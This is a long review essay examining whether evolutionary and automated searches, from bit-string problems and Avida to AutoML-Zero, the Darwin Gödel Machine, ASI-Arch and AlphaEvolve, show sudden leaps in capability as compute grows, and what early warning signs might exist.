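OneMax rewards every correct bit, so it has no long plateaus until the end. In *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998) studied a problem made up entirely of plateaus. Their "Royal Staircase" divides a string into blocks and gives a point for each completed block of ones, counting from the left and stopping at the first incomplete block. With four blocks of ten bits, a block with nine correct bits scores the same as a block with none.

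The search holds M strings. Each round it copies strings in proportion to their scores and flips each bit with probability q. The average score stays flat for long periods, called epochs, and then rises in short bursts when a string with one more block appears and its descendants spread. During an epoch the best strings drift among equally good variants until one of them gains the next block. In this model the chance of this is the same in every round, so how long an epoch has lasted doesn't help predict when it will end.

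The bursts depend on the population being limited. An infinite population would contain every possible 40-bit string from the start, and its average score would rise smoothly within a few rounds as the best strings multiplied. A finite population should behave similarly if it is at least as large as the number of possible strings (2⁴⁰, or about a trillion). With M = 150, the search took about 190,000 trials on average to find the best string, with a standard deviation of about 100,000.

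In many runs the best score jumped briefly and then fell back because the higher-scoring string left no surviving copies. In one run with six blocks of six bits, the best string was steadily present from about round 530 to round 570, then vanished until after round 800.

The risk of losing good strings produces what van Nimwegen and Crutchfield call a generalised error threshold. The name comes from molecular evolution, where an error threshold is the mutation rate above which a population can't maintain its best sequence. Their version is a smooth boundary between combinations of mutation rate and population size that let the search find the best string fairly quickly and combinations where it practically never does.

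A simple estimate gives the upper limit on the mutation rate for four blocks of ten bits. Every string starts with one point, so a string with three complete blocks scores 4 and a string with two scores 3. The better string therefore gets 4/3 as many copies. But it has ten more bits that must survive copying, which happens with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, where q is the mutation rate per bit. Its advantage disappears when (4/3)(1 − q)¹⁰ = 1, or q = 0.028. Above this rate, the search fails at any population size.

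At the lower rate of q = 0.011, the better string keeps an advantage of about 19 percent per round. Random variation in copying has a relative size of about 1/√M, which equals this advantage at M ≈ 27. Smaller populations tend to lose the better strings by chance. In experiments with somewhat higher mutation rates, the number of trials rose steeply as M fell towards 50 but increased only slowly as M grew beyond about 200, so a population that is too small adds far more trials than one that is too large.

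Their "threshold" is approximate, because a perfectly sharp error threshold generally exists only for infinite populations and infinitely long strings. In their finite searches, the computation required rises steeply but continuously. The settings that require the least computation also lie close to the boundary, where the search barely retains its best strings. A developer who tuned such a search for efficiency could end up near this boundary without noticing, and a slightly higher mutation rate or smaller population could then make the search much worse.

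### Crossing a valley

On the staircase, a string loses no fitness on its way to the next block. Sometimes, though, a population can reach a better design only by passing through a worse one, which biologists call crossing a fitness valley. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, calculated how often a population crosses such a valley when an easier improvement is also available. In their model, a lineage can follow only one of two paths. The first is a single mutation that brings a modest benefit at once but leads to no further improvement. The second takes two mutations, the first of them harmful or neutral, and ends at a higher fitness.

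A population can cross in three main ways, depending on its size.

- **Sequential fixation** occurs in small populations. Chance outweighs selection, so the harmful first mutation can spread to every member, and the second mutation follows later.
- **Stochastic tunnelling** occurs in larger populations. The first mutation stays rare, but one of its few carriers acquires the second mutation before the line dies out.
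- **Semi-deterministic tunnelling** occurs in very large populations, where new carriers of the first mutation appear in nearly every generation. Only the arrival of a successful second mutation is still a matter of luck.

The chance of crossing falls at first as the population grows, then rises. In medium-sized populations, selection is strong enough to remove the harmful first mutation, but double mutants are too rare to appear before the easy improvement takes over. A researcher who compared only small and medium populations would wrongly expect very large ones to be worse at finding distant designs.

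Ochs and Desai derived the chance that a very large population will cross as 1 − e^(−2NΓ), where N is now the number of organisms and Γ combines the mutation rates and the fitness differences. For any chosen chance of crossing, they call the N that gives it a threshold size. But the formula has nearly the same form as the one for independent trials, so the same 22-fold range applies wherever the formula holds.

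Crossing a deeper valley takes a far larger population. If both paths begin with one more harmful mutation, the required N is multiplied by that mutation's reduction in fitness divided by its rate. If the mutation reduced fitness by 1 percent and occurred at a rate of one in 100,000, the required N would be a thousand times larger.

### From toy problems to searches for AI

The results on OneMax and the Royal Staircase show that a modest change in population size can turn a nearly hopeless search into a quick one, even when the landscape is not difficult. The sharp thresholds in population size arise because the search can lose its best candidates. A program can usually avoid that by saving them to disk, which takes few resources, so the (1,λ) threshold is a poor model of an AI search that keeps an archive. The threshold becomes more relevant if scores are noisy, because a bad candidate with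 a lucky score can displace a good one. It also becomes more relevant if the environment keeps changing, as in the open-ended searches Clune proposed, because an old high score may no longer show that a candidate is good.

If a search does lose candidates, a developer could estimate the threshold from a small run by counting how often a child matches its parent and how often it does better. On OneMax, about 37 percent of children match a nearly perfect parent. If only 1 in 100 matched and 1 in 100,000 did better, the balance used above would require about 520 children per round instead of 12. These rates would probably change as the search improved, so the developer would need to repeat the estimate.

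Valley crossing is closer to what people fear from a search over learning algorithms, where a useful design might need several parts that each make performance worse on their own. But Ochs and Desai's formula requires the mutation rates, how much less fit each intermediate design is, and the number of steps. Nobody knows these for the path to a powerful learning algorithm, so we can't use the formula to tell whether such a search would need a thousand candidates or 10³⁰.

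The theorems also give no reason to expect something far stronger beyond a threshold. They are about how long a search takes to reach a best string whose score the researcher fixed in advance. Increasing the children per round from 8 to 12 in the 1,000-bit search improves the result from about 992 correct bits to 1,000.

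## Have evolving programs made sudden leaps in experiments?

Experiments on evolving computer programs are closer to what Clune proposed than bit-string problems are, because a program can gain an ability that none of its ancestors had. Researchers have examined two such systems in enough detail to show what came before each leap.

### The EQU experiment

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a platform in which small programs copy themselves, make random copying errors and compete for processor time. Each population held 3,600 programs and started from identical copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of those instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing.

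A program ran faster, and so copied itself more often, if it could perform any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two numbers have the same bit. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, and EQU needs at least five uses of it. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

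| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genotypes (distinct programs) than those in the first row, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. With zero successes in 50 runs, their true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, but not close to the 46 percent in the first row. In the middle row, at least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 different sets of rewards, so no single simpler function was essential.

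Lenski and colleagues then traced the exact ancestry of one successful population. They counted a step whenever a child differed from its parent, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these was step 110, which destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest functions. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, so the population had crossed a small fitness valley to reach it.

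Such detours seem to matter in general. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared normal populations of digital organisms with populations that could not keep harmful mutations. The normal populations reached higher fitness.

Within a run, EQU appeared suddenly. In all 23 successful populations, only one or two mutations separated the first program with EQU from its parent. In the population the researchers traced, the final mutation added EQU but removed AND, which had a reward of 4. That trade alone would make a program run eight times as fast. Yet EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

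A plot of EQU alone would have shown a plateau and then a leap, but a plot of all nine functions would have shown progress during the plateau. The parents of the first EQU programs could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. The number of simpler functions a program could perform would have been a fair sign that EQU was within reach, but a poor guide to when it would appear, since it first appeared anywhere from step 51 to step 721. The researchers could also make this count only because they knew which simpler functions lead towards EQU.

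These experiments used a single population size, so they cannot reveal a population-size threshold. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) ran Avida with populations from 10 to 10,000 for 250,000 generations each. Surviving populations of 10 evolved a median of four new functions. Those of 1,000 and 10,000 evolved a median of one, and all sizes between 10 and 1,000 evolved a median of zero. The smallest populations did well because chance let them keep slightly harmful insertions, which made their programs longer and gave later mutations more code to alter. But 47 of the 100 populations of 10 died out, and the advantage disappeared when deletions were nine times as common as insertions. The dip at medium sizes resembles Ochs and Desai's result for valley crossing, and the results do not look like a threshold.

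### Rerunning evolution from saved programs

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, looked for hidden progress towards an ability more relevant to AI. Their Avida programs followed a path on which random numbers signalled left and right turns. Each program got new numbers at birth, so it could follow the path perfectly only by learning during its lifetime which number meant left. Evolution was the outer loop, and learning within a program's lifetime was the inner loop. Such learning evolved in 16 of 200 populations.

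The researchers took four lines of descent that had evolved learning, restarted evolution about 50 times from saved programs along each line, and counted how often learning evolved again. This is close to an experiment that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had suggested for open-ended searches. In every line, a single step raised the chance of evolving learning by 36 to 64 percentage points, and learning itself appeared 8 to 91 steps later. In one line, the chance was 20 percent at step 480 and 92 percent at step 484, but the programs could not learn until step 537.

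Of the four decisive steps, one raised fitness when it occurred, one lowered it, and two had no effect. Ferguson and Ofria found nothing that would have distinguished these steps from others at the time. Four lines are a small sample, and the researchers picked short ones to save computing time, so sharp rises may be less common elsewhere.

The chance of later success is a hidden measure of progress, but it did not rise steadily here. It sometimes fell, and most of its gains came in a few jumps. It would also be awkward to use as an early warning, because a developer could measure it only by running the search many times from its current state, and the runs that showed an ability was close would be the ones that produced it.

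### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Avida starts with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying could arise from random programs. Their main experiment used a "soup" of 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language, BFF, has ten instructions, and most byte values do nothing. In each epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and splits it in two again. Programs can write to their own bytes and their partner's, so both can change.

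The soup is not strictly a search process, because nothing in it scores the programs. But once a program can overwrite its partners with copies of itself, the number of copies it leaves acts as its fitness.

To detect a takeover by such a program, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defined *high-order entropy* as the Shannon entropy of the soup's individual bytes, which measures how varied they are, minus the soup's Kolmogorov complexity per byte. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the researchers used the soup's size after compression with a standard program.

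Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and do not compress, so their high-order entropy is about 0. A soup full of copies of one program with 64 different bytes has an entropy of 6 bits per byte and compresses to almost nothing, so its high-order entropy is near 6. A soup of zeros scores 0 because all its bytes are the same.

The researchers also gave every byte a tracer token, a label that recorded when and where the byte first appeared and was copied along with it. A soup starts with about 8 million different tokens. Without a takeover, the number slowly falls to about 3 million and stays there. In a takeover, it drops suddenly and a few tokens fill the soup. In one run, the researchers traced the tokens back to a single program at about epoch 2,355. That first replicator could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over later.

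A takeover occurred in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, sometimes almost at once. The researchers ran several controls:

- Runs without random mutations had takeovers about as often. When the pattern of pairings was fixed as well, the share rose to about 50 percent.
- Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, so replicators were rarely present at the start.
- With one hand-written replicator added, 22 percent of runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. Most replicators probably die out before they can spread.

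Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. The controls show that neither a lucky start nor mutation is necessary, but not that the soup builds up towards a replicator. If the chance of a takeover had stayed at 3 in 1,000 for every 128 epochs, about 31 percent of runs would have had one by epoch 16,000. That is not far from the observed 40 percent, given that a rate based on only three takeovers is imprecise.

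The takeover is an abrupt jump within a run because the number of copies grows exponentially. A replicator typically fills half of a well-mixed soup of n programs in about log n epochs. If the number of copies doubles each epoch, there are 1,024 after ten epochs, under 1 percent of the soup, and six epochs later they fill half of it. High-order entropy can therefore confirm a takeover but gives little warning of one. It rose during the first 1,000 epochs, but it did so consistently across runs and then fell again on average.

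The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators arose. In a version of Forth, a single instruction can copy itself into the partner program, and almost all runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. Replicators planted in these soups often took over, but none arose by itself in billions of executions. A given string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ random draws, although other replicators may exist. A researcher watching one of these soups would see much the same flat line as in a BFF soup just before a takeover.

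### How much plain random sampling explains

A reanalysis in *BFF* by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, separates two events that the earlier measurements had combined: the first appearance of a replicator and its takeover of the soup. The new test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations in several parallel chains. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive reliably.

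The researchers could use this test to compare the soup with programs sampled at random. They mainly used a dialect of BFF slightly different from the 2024 one, but report very similar results in other dialects.

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
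| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup found a replicator about six times faster than blind sampling, but sampling with a better mix of bytes was faster than the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that pairing programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. That seems right, but the best mixes came from people who knew what a replicator needs. For instance, the byte 64 makes it easier for a program to start copying at the same position in its partner, 64 bytes further on.

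The researchers also tried changing existing programs, altering between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 bytes per round. When all byte values were equally likely, the first replicator appeared after 200 million to 950 million programs, far slower than in the soup. With the best mix of byte values, it appeared after 0.5 million to 1.9 million. The choice of bytes therefore mattered more than whether programs interacted.

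Random sampling cannot explain the takeover, because programs that never meet cannot copy themselves over one another. The takeover also does not show that the replicator was built up gradually. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction in which a program joined pieces from too many earlier merges, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. All but the strictest limits slowed their appearance only somewhat.

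This evidence suggests that the leap in the soup happens when a replicator arises by chance and then multiplies exponentially. If so, the chance of finding a replicator should rise over the same 22-fold range of trials as in any other search by independent trials, and a larger soup would produce one in fewer epochs without crossing a threshold. Neither paper includes an experiment that varies only the size of the soup, so these predictions are untested.

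One possible precursor was the share of bytes that change per interaction, which in the main dialect rose from about 1 percent to about 2 percent before climbing steeply during the takeover. In other dialects this share tended to stay level until the takeover began, so it is not a reliable signal. Testing programs directly for replication would give some warning, because a replicator has to exist before it can spread, but this works only for abilities people already know how to test for.

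### Adding tasks to the soup

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined the two approaches by rewarding programs in a soup for solving problems. They placed 2¹⁹ random 32-byte programs for the Z80 processor in 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to compute. A program that computed it correctly became more likely to interact with others, but still had to evolve its own way of copying itself. One interaction in twenty was with a program drawn from the whole population, so solutions could move between niches.

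The linked niches solved linear, quadratic and cubic polynomials. When the researchers gave the entire population a single polynomial, 32 times as many programs worked on it, but these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Niches with no exchange between them solved only linear polynomials, and too much exchange also worsened results.

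This is the nearest thing to experimental support for Clune's claim that the same compute can fail without the right ingredients and succeed with them. His list of building blocks included separate niches and a way to move between them. The EQU results are similar, since the populations differed in what the researchers rewarded. In both cases the jump came from a change in design rather than a larger compute budget, and the successful design worked by supplying stepping stones. Solutions to the harder polynomials tended to descend from programs that had solved particular easier ones, so anyone watching all 32 niches could have seen progress before the hardest polynomial was solved.

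The number of solved tasks could still mislead. The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that could compute. A more compact replicator then took over, which needed only a few bytes and left the rest free. It always spread before the number of solved tasks grew. Counting compact replicators would therefore have given an early warning while that number was still low, but only to someone who already knew that compactness mattered.

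## Has searching over architectures, learning algorithms and agents produced jumps?

Researchers have built searches for each of Clune's three pillars: architectures, learning algorithms and environments. More recently, they have also searched over agents, which are programs that direct a language model to carry out tasks. Within a single run, the best score has sometimes risen in steps. Only one of the projects described here compared widely different search budgets, and its success rate rose gradually as the budget grew.

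### Architecture search and the random baseline

Early architecture searches are a poor test of the argument for sudden gains, because there was little for them to find. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared ENAS, then a leading search method, with random search that stopped training weak candidates early. Random search did at least as well on both benchmarks, which were predicting text and classifying small images. A second version, in which candidates shared trained weights, did better still.

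*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) attributed random search's success to the way people build these search spaces. Designers supply layers that experts have already refined, along with rules for joining them, so good candidates are common. If one architecture in ten is close to the best available, 22 random draws have a 90 percent chance of including one. No search method can make a dramatic discovery in a space like that. Random search's success is therefore weak evidence about spaces where good designs are rare.

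### Learning algorithms from elementary operations

Real and colleagues built a search space in which good designs are very rare. Each candidate is a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the right answer. The programs can use 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. In each round, the search picks a few programs at random from the population, copies the best of them, usually with a random change, and deletes the oldest program.

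Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are by sampling programs at random and counting those that beat a hand-written reference. About one in 10⁷ did so when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship, and closer to one in 10¹² did on the hardest of their simple tasks, even though they had made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the programs' length. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on the straight-line task, and its lead grew as good programs became rarer. They attribute this advantage to stepping stones, intermediate programs that lead to better ones.

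On tasks that needed a small neural network, random search found nothing, but evolution found the network. When the researchers scored programs on a single task, the winner had the right answers for that task written into its code. When they instead used 100 tasks that each needed different weights, evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network.

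The main experiment allowed nearly all the operations and ran 10,000 processes for five days. It started from empty programs and collected several separate improvements on the way to its best algorithm, which combined four techniques that people already knew. The researchers removed each technique in turn and retuned what was left:

| Technique removed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
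| Averaging the weights over training | 4.11 |
| Multiplying inputs together | 1.46 |
| Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length | 1.20 |
| Adding noise to the input | 0.16 |

The finished algorithm classified pairs of image types with 84.1 percent accuracy, against 82.2 percent for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7 percent for a linear model. The search rediscovered decades of human work but improved only slightly on the neural network.

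Repeated runs also give some idea of how much luck mattered. Starting from a working neural network, the researchers ran 30 searches in which candidates had little time to train. All 30 produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 when candidates had more time. With very little training data, 8 of 30 searches produced algorithms that add noise inside the network, and none did with more data.

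### POET's detours

POET, the program that invents obstacle courses for simulated walking robots, gives the clearest evidence that a search can depend on stepping stones nobody would have chosen. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained one robot per course and regularly tried robots on each other's courses. They then took difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to solve them without it.

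Training a robot from scratch on such a course failed, as did a curriculum that gradually made the course harder until it matched the target. POET had succeeded by moving robots between courses, and the researchers could not have predicted some of the useful moves.

As in the EQU experiment, the successful search differed from the failed ones in its design. Wang and colleagues conclude that direct training can't solve many of these courses, though failure at one budget doesn't rule out success at a much larger one. The achievements were also modest. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

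### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A team that includes Clune has since applied the same ideas to programs that rewrite themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its search starts with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The search can change any of the agent's code, including its tools and instructions, but does not retrain the language model.

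In each iteration, the search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A language model reads the record of one of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The search scores each new agent on programming tasks and archives those that can still edit code, which was about half of them.

An agent is more likely to become a parent the higher it scores and the fewer working offspring it has. Under the paper's formula, an agent that solves 20 percent of tasks and has no working offspring has about the same chance as one that solves 50 percent and has nine. Weak agents can therefore still become parents and may lead to better ones.

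After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the search probably favoured agents that were lucky on the 50 tasks.

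Zhang and colleagues describe a continuous increase in performance, which came from many small changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so none scored far above the others.

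The researchers also ran weakened versions of the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; modifies only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, but letting improved agents make the changes also added about 10 points on each benchmark. This is some evidence that better agents are better at improving agents. A runaway process would require that effect to keep growing, and 80 iterations are too few to tell whether it does. The comparison also uses equal numbers of iterations rather than equal spending, and the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each on SWE-bench.

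The most abrupt gain came after the search had finished, when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best SWE-bench agent went from 50 to 59.5 percent, while the starting agent went from 20 to 19 percent. The new model helped only in combination with the evolved code, a small example of the interaction between parts that Clune had in mind. This did not happen with the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored 36.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent scored 35.6 percent with the same model.

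Later systems change how the search chooses parents, or let it rewrite more of itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This resembles what Ferguson and Ofria measured when they restarted evolution from saved programs. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's makers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the clade rating exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, a search can only estimate that rating.

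The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its own rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that a later system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. In Clune's argument, a person supplies the missing ingredient, but a search that can rewrite its own method might supply one during a run, when nobody is comparing designs.

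### ASI-Arch and its straight line

The boldest claim about compute comes from ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that design neural networks. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to linear attention, a family of designs that need computation in proportion to the length of a text, whereas standard attention needs computation in proportion to the square of the length. The agents start from a human design called DeltaNet, write new versions as code, train them and study the results. They also draw on notes from about 100 research papers.

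ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. The researchers retested about 150 of those at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. The project used about 20,000 GPU hours. The number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries.

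That conclusion is true in a weak sense. A count of successes rises in a straight line whenever each attempt has the same chance of success, here about 1 in 17, so a random search that never improved would produce the same line. The argument about sudden gains concerns how good the best design is, which the count doesn't measure. Since three-quarters of the candidates beat the starting point, this search space also looks more like those of early architecture search than like AutoML-Zero's.

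The final gains were small. Xu and colleagues trained five new designs at 1.3 billion parameters and averaged each one's accuracy over 14 tests. The best scored 52.01 percent, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The claim that ASI-Arch achieved nearly three times Mamba2's improvement comes from their gains over DeltaNet, which were 0.97 and 0.34 points. The best new design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the six that had not. All five new designs also trained more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory.

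The shape of the score curve depended partly on how the researchers defined fitness. They averaged three parts: the improvement in training error, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's opinion of the design. They passed the first two through a function that compresses large gains. Average fitness among the top 50 designs rose quickly for about 400 experiments and slowed at about 900, although training errors and benchmark scores kept improving. The choice of measure can therefore make a curve level off, as well as make it jump.

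Shorter runs with a newer language model show steps more clearly. In one, the best score out of 3 stayed at 2.35 from 20 results to 100, then reached 2.52 by 120. In another, which used notes compiled by AI, the best score rose from 2.35 after 40 results to 2.55 after 80 and stayed there. A repeat of the first run ended at 2.43. These jumps within a run are small, and plateaus of this length are normal in any search that keeps the best of many draws.

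Later searches in the same area have not produced an obvious leap either. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, and for architectures it again reports a gain over DeltaNet nearly three times that of Mamba2. The search in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) tested only 63 candidates. Its best design adds a second memory to GDN2, a recent human design, and updates that memory first. The second memory stores information relevant to every query. The new design still worked well at about 1.3 billion parameters.

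### What happened at different budgets

Most of these projects can't show whether results jump as the search budget grows. Zhang and colleagues gave every search 80 iterations and left open whether a longer run would gain more. Xu and colleagues' straight line comes from a single run. Comparing that run's 1,773 experiments with the 63 in the later search wouldn't isolate the effect of budget, because the two searches used different methods and started from different designs.

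AutoML-Zero is the exception. In a supplement, Real and colleagues report running a simplified version of their main search 100 times with 10 processes, 100 times with 100 processes and 30 times with 1,000 processes. They counted a run as a success if its best program beat a plain neural network, which scored 75.0 percent on these tasks. The last column below shows what the other success rates would be, given the 10 percent rate at 100 processes, if each process had the same independent chance of success.

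| Processes | Average best accuracy | Successful runs | Expected from independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.5% | 0% | 1% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 10% | 10% (by assumption) |
| 1,000 | 73.8% | 53% | 65% |

With only 30 runs at the largest size, the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 percent, so the results fit the lottery well but not a sharp threshold. If success had taken 25 hidden steps, as in the earlier example, a rate of 10 percent at 100 processes would have risen to 90 percent at about 170 and practically 100 percent at 1,000.

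A second set of runs used a smaller search space and an easier target, a linear model. The success rate was 3 percent with one process, 23 percent with 10 and 59 percent with 100. If the processes had succeeded independently of each other, the rate with 100 would have been about 95 percent. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the processes exchanged programs, which made their populations more alike.

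Improving the method had a larger effect than adding processes. With 1,000 processes, the most basic version of the search never succeeded in 30 runs, and letting processes exchange programs left the success rate at zero. The rate rose to 13 percent when the search also recognised duplicate programs, then to 27 percent with a second set of images, and then to 53 percent when it also stopped weak candidates early. The full method succeeded more often with 100 processes than the two simplest versions did with 1,000.

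This supports Clune's view that ingredients can matter more than compute, but the search had some success without all of them. Two of the ingredients also acted partly as extra compute, since recognising duplicates made the search about four times as fast and stopping weak candidates made it about five times as fast. The tests went only as far as 1,000 ordinary processor cores and a target that people had reached decades earlier, so they do not rule out a threshold at a much larger scale or for a much harder discovery.

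## Does a language model proposing the candidates make search smoother?

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and most random changes to a working program break it. A language model has learned from a lot of human-written code, so it can propose changes that a programmer might try. If more of the proposals are improvements, the search should spend less time on plateaus and depend less on a single lucky change.

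### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, established the method. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent and a few others as inspiration.
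2. A language model reads these programs and their scores, and writes edits to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from small language models and didn't benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve works on files of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and performs better with more capable models. The drop in samples can't be attributed to better models alone, because AlphaEvolve also gives the model more context and feedback.

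AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years among methods that can also be applied to larger matrices by dividing them into grids of smaller ones.

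AlphaEvolve used evolution to edit a program that searches for multiplication methods with gradients, rather than editing the methods directly. The successful program took 15 mutations. Among other things, these changed the rule for updating the numbers in a method, shrank their random starting values, added noise, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole numbers or half-integers, so that rounding would give an exact method.

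The number of multiplications can only fall in whole steps, so scoring that number alone would have left the search on long plateaus. But the evaluator ran each program from several random starts and also scored the fraction of starts that reached the lowest number. Before any program had reached 48, one that reached 49 from three starts in ten could beat one that reached it from one in ten. Some of the intermediate steps in the search therefore came from the researchers' scoring method, not from the language model.

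The improvements were also small. For 14 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply the matrices that used one to three fewer multiplications than the best known method. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. Most of the examples Novikov and colleagues illustrate are improvements of less than 1 percent.

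### Steady proposers and sporadic ones

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Darwin Gödel Machine team) compared 15 language models as proposers in the same simple search. It used eight tasks, two of each kind: finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, writing prompts for another model, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each run had 30 generations of 10 offspring, with parents drawn from the best fifth of the population. Every model did every task twice from the same starting population, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

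The strong proposers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions. The weak ones kept jumping between distant regions, and their occasional breakthroughs were followed by stagnation. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B-Instruct were about equally good without any search. During the search, Gemini's routes kept improving, while Mistral produced many novel routes but improved little. Across all models, novelty did not predict the final result.

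The rate of breakthroughs, which the researchers defined as improvements on the best score so far, explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as a language model's skill without search. That comparison is partly circular, because a run that beats its own record more often will tend to end higher. A better measure is how often offspring beat their own parents. When the researchers added this rate to a statistical model that already included skill without search and the size of each edit, the share of variation explained rose from 20 to 37 percent, and the other two factors no longer had significant effects.

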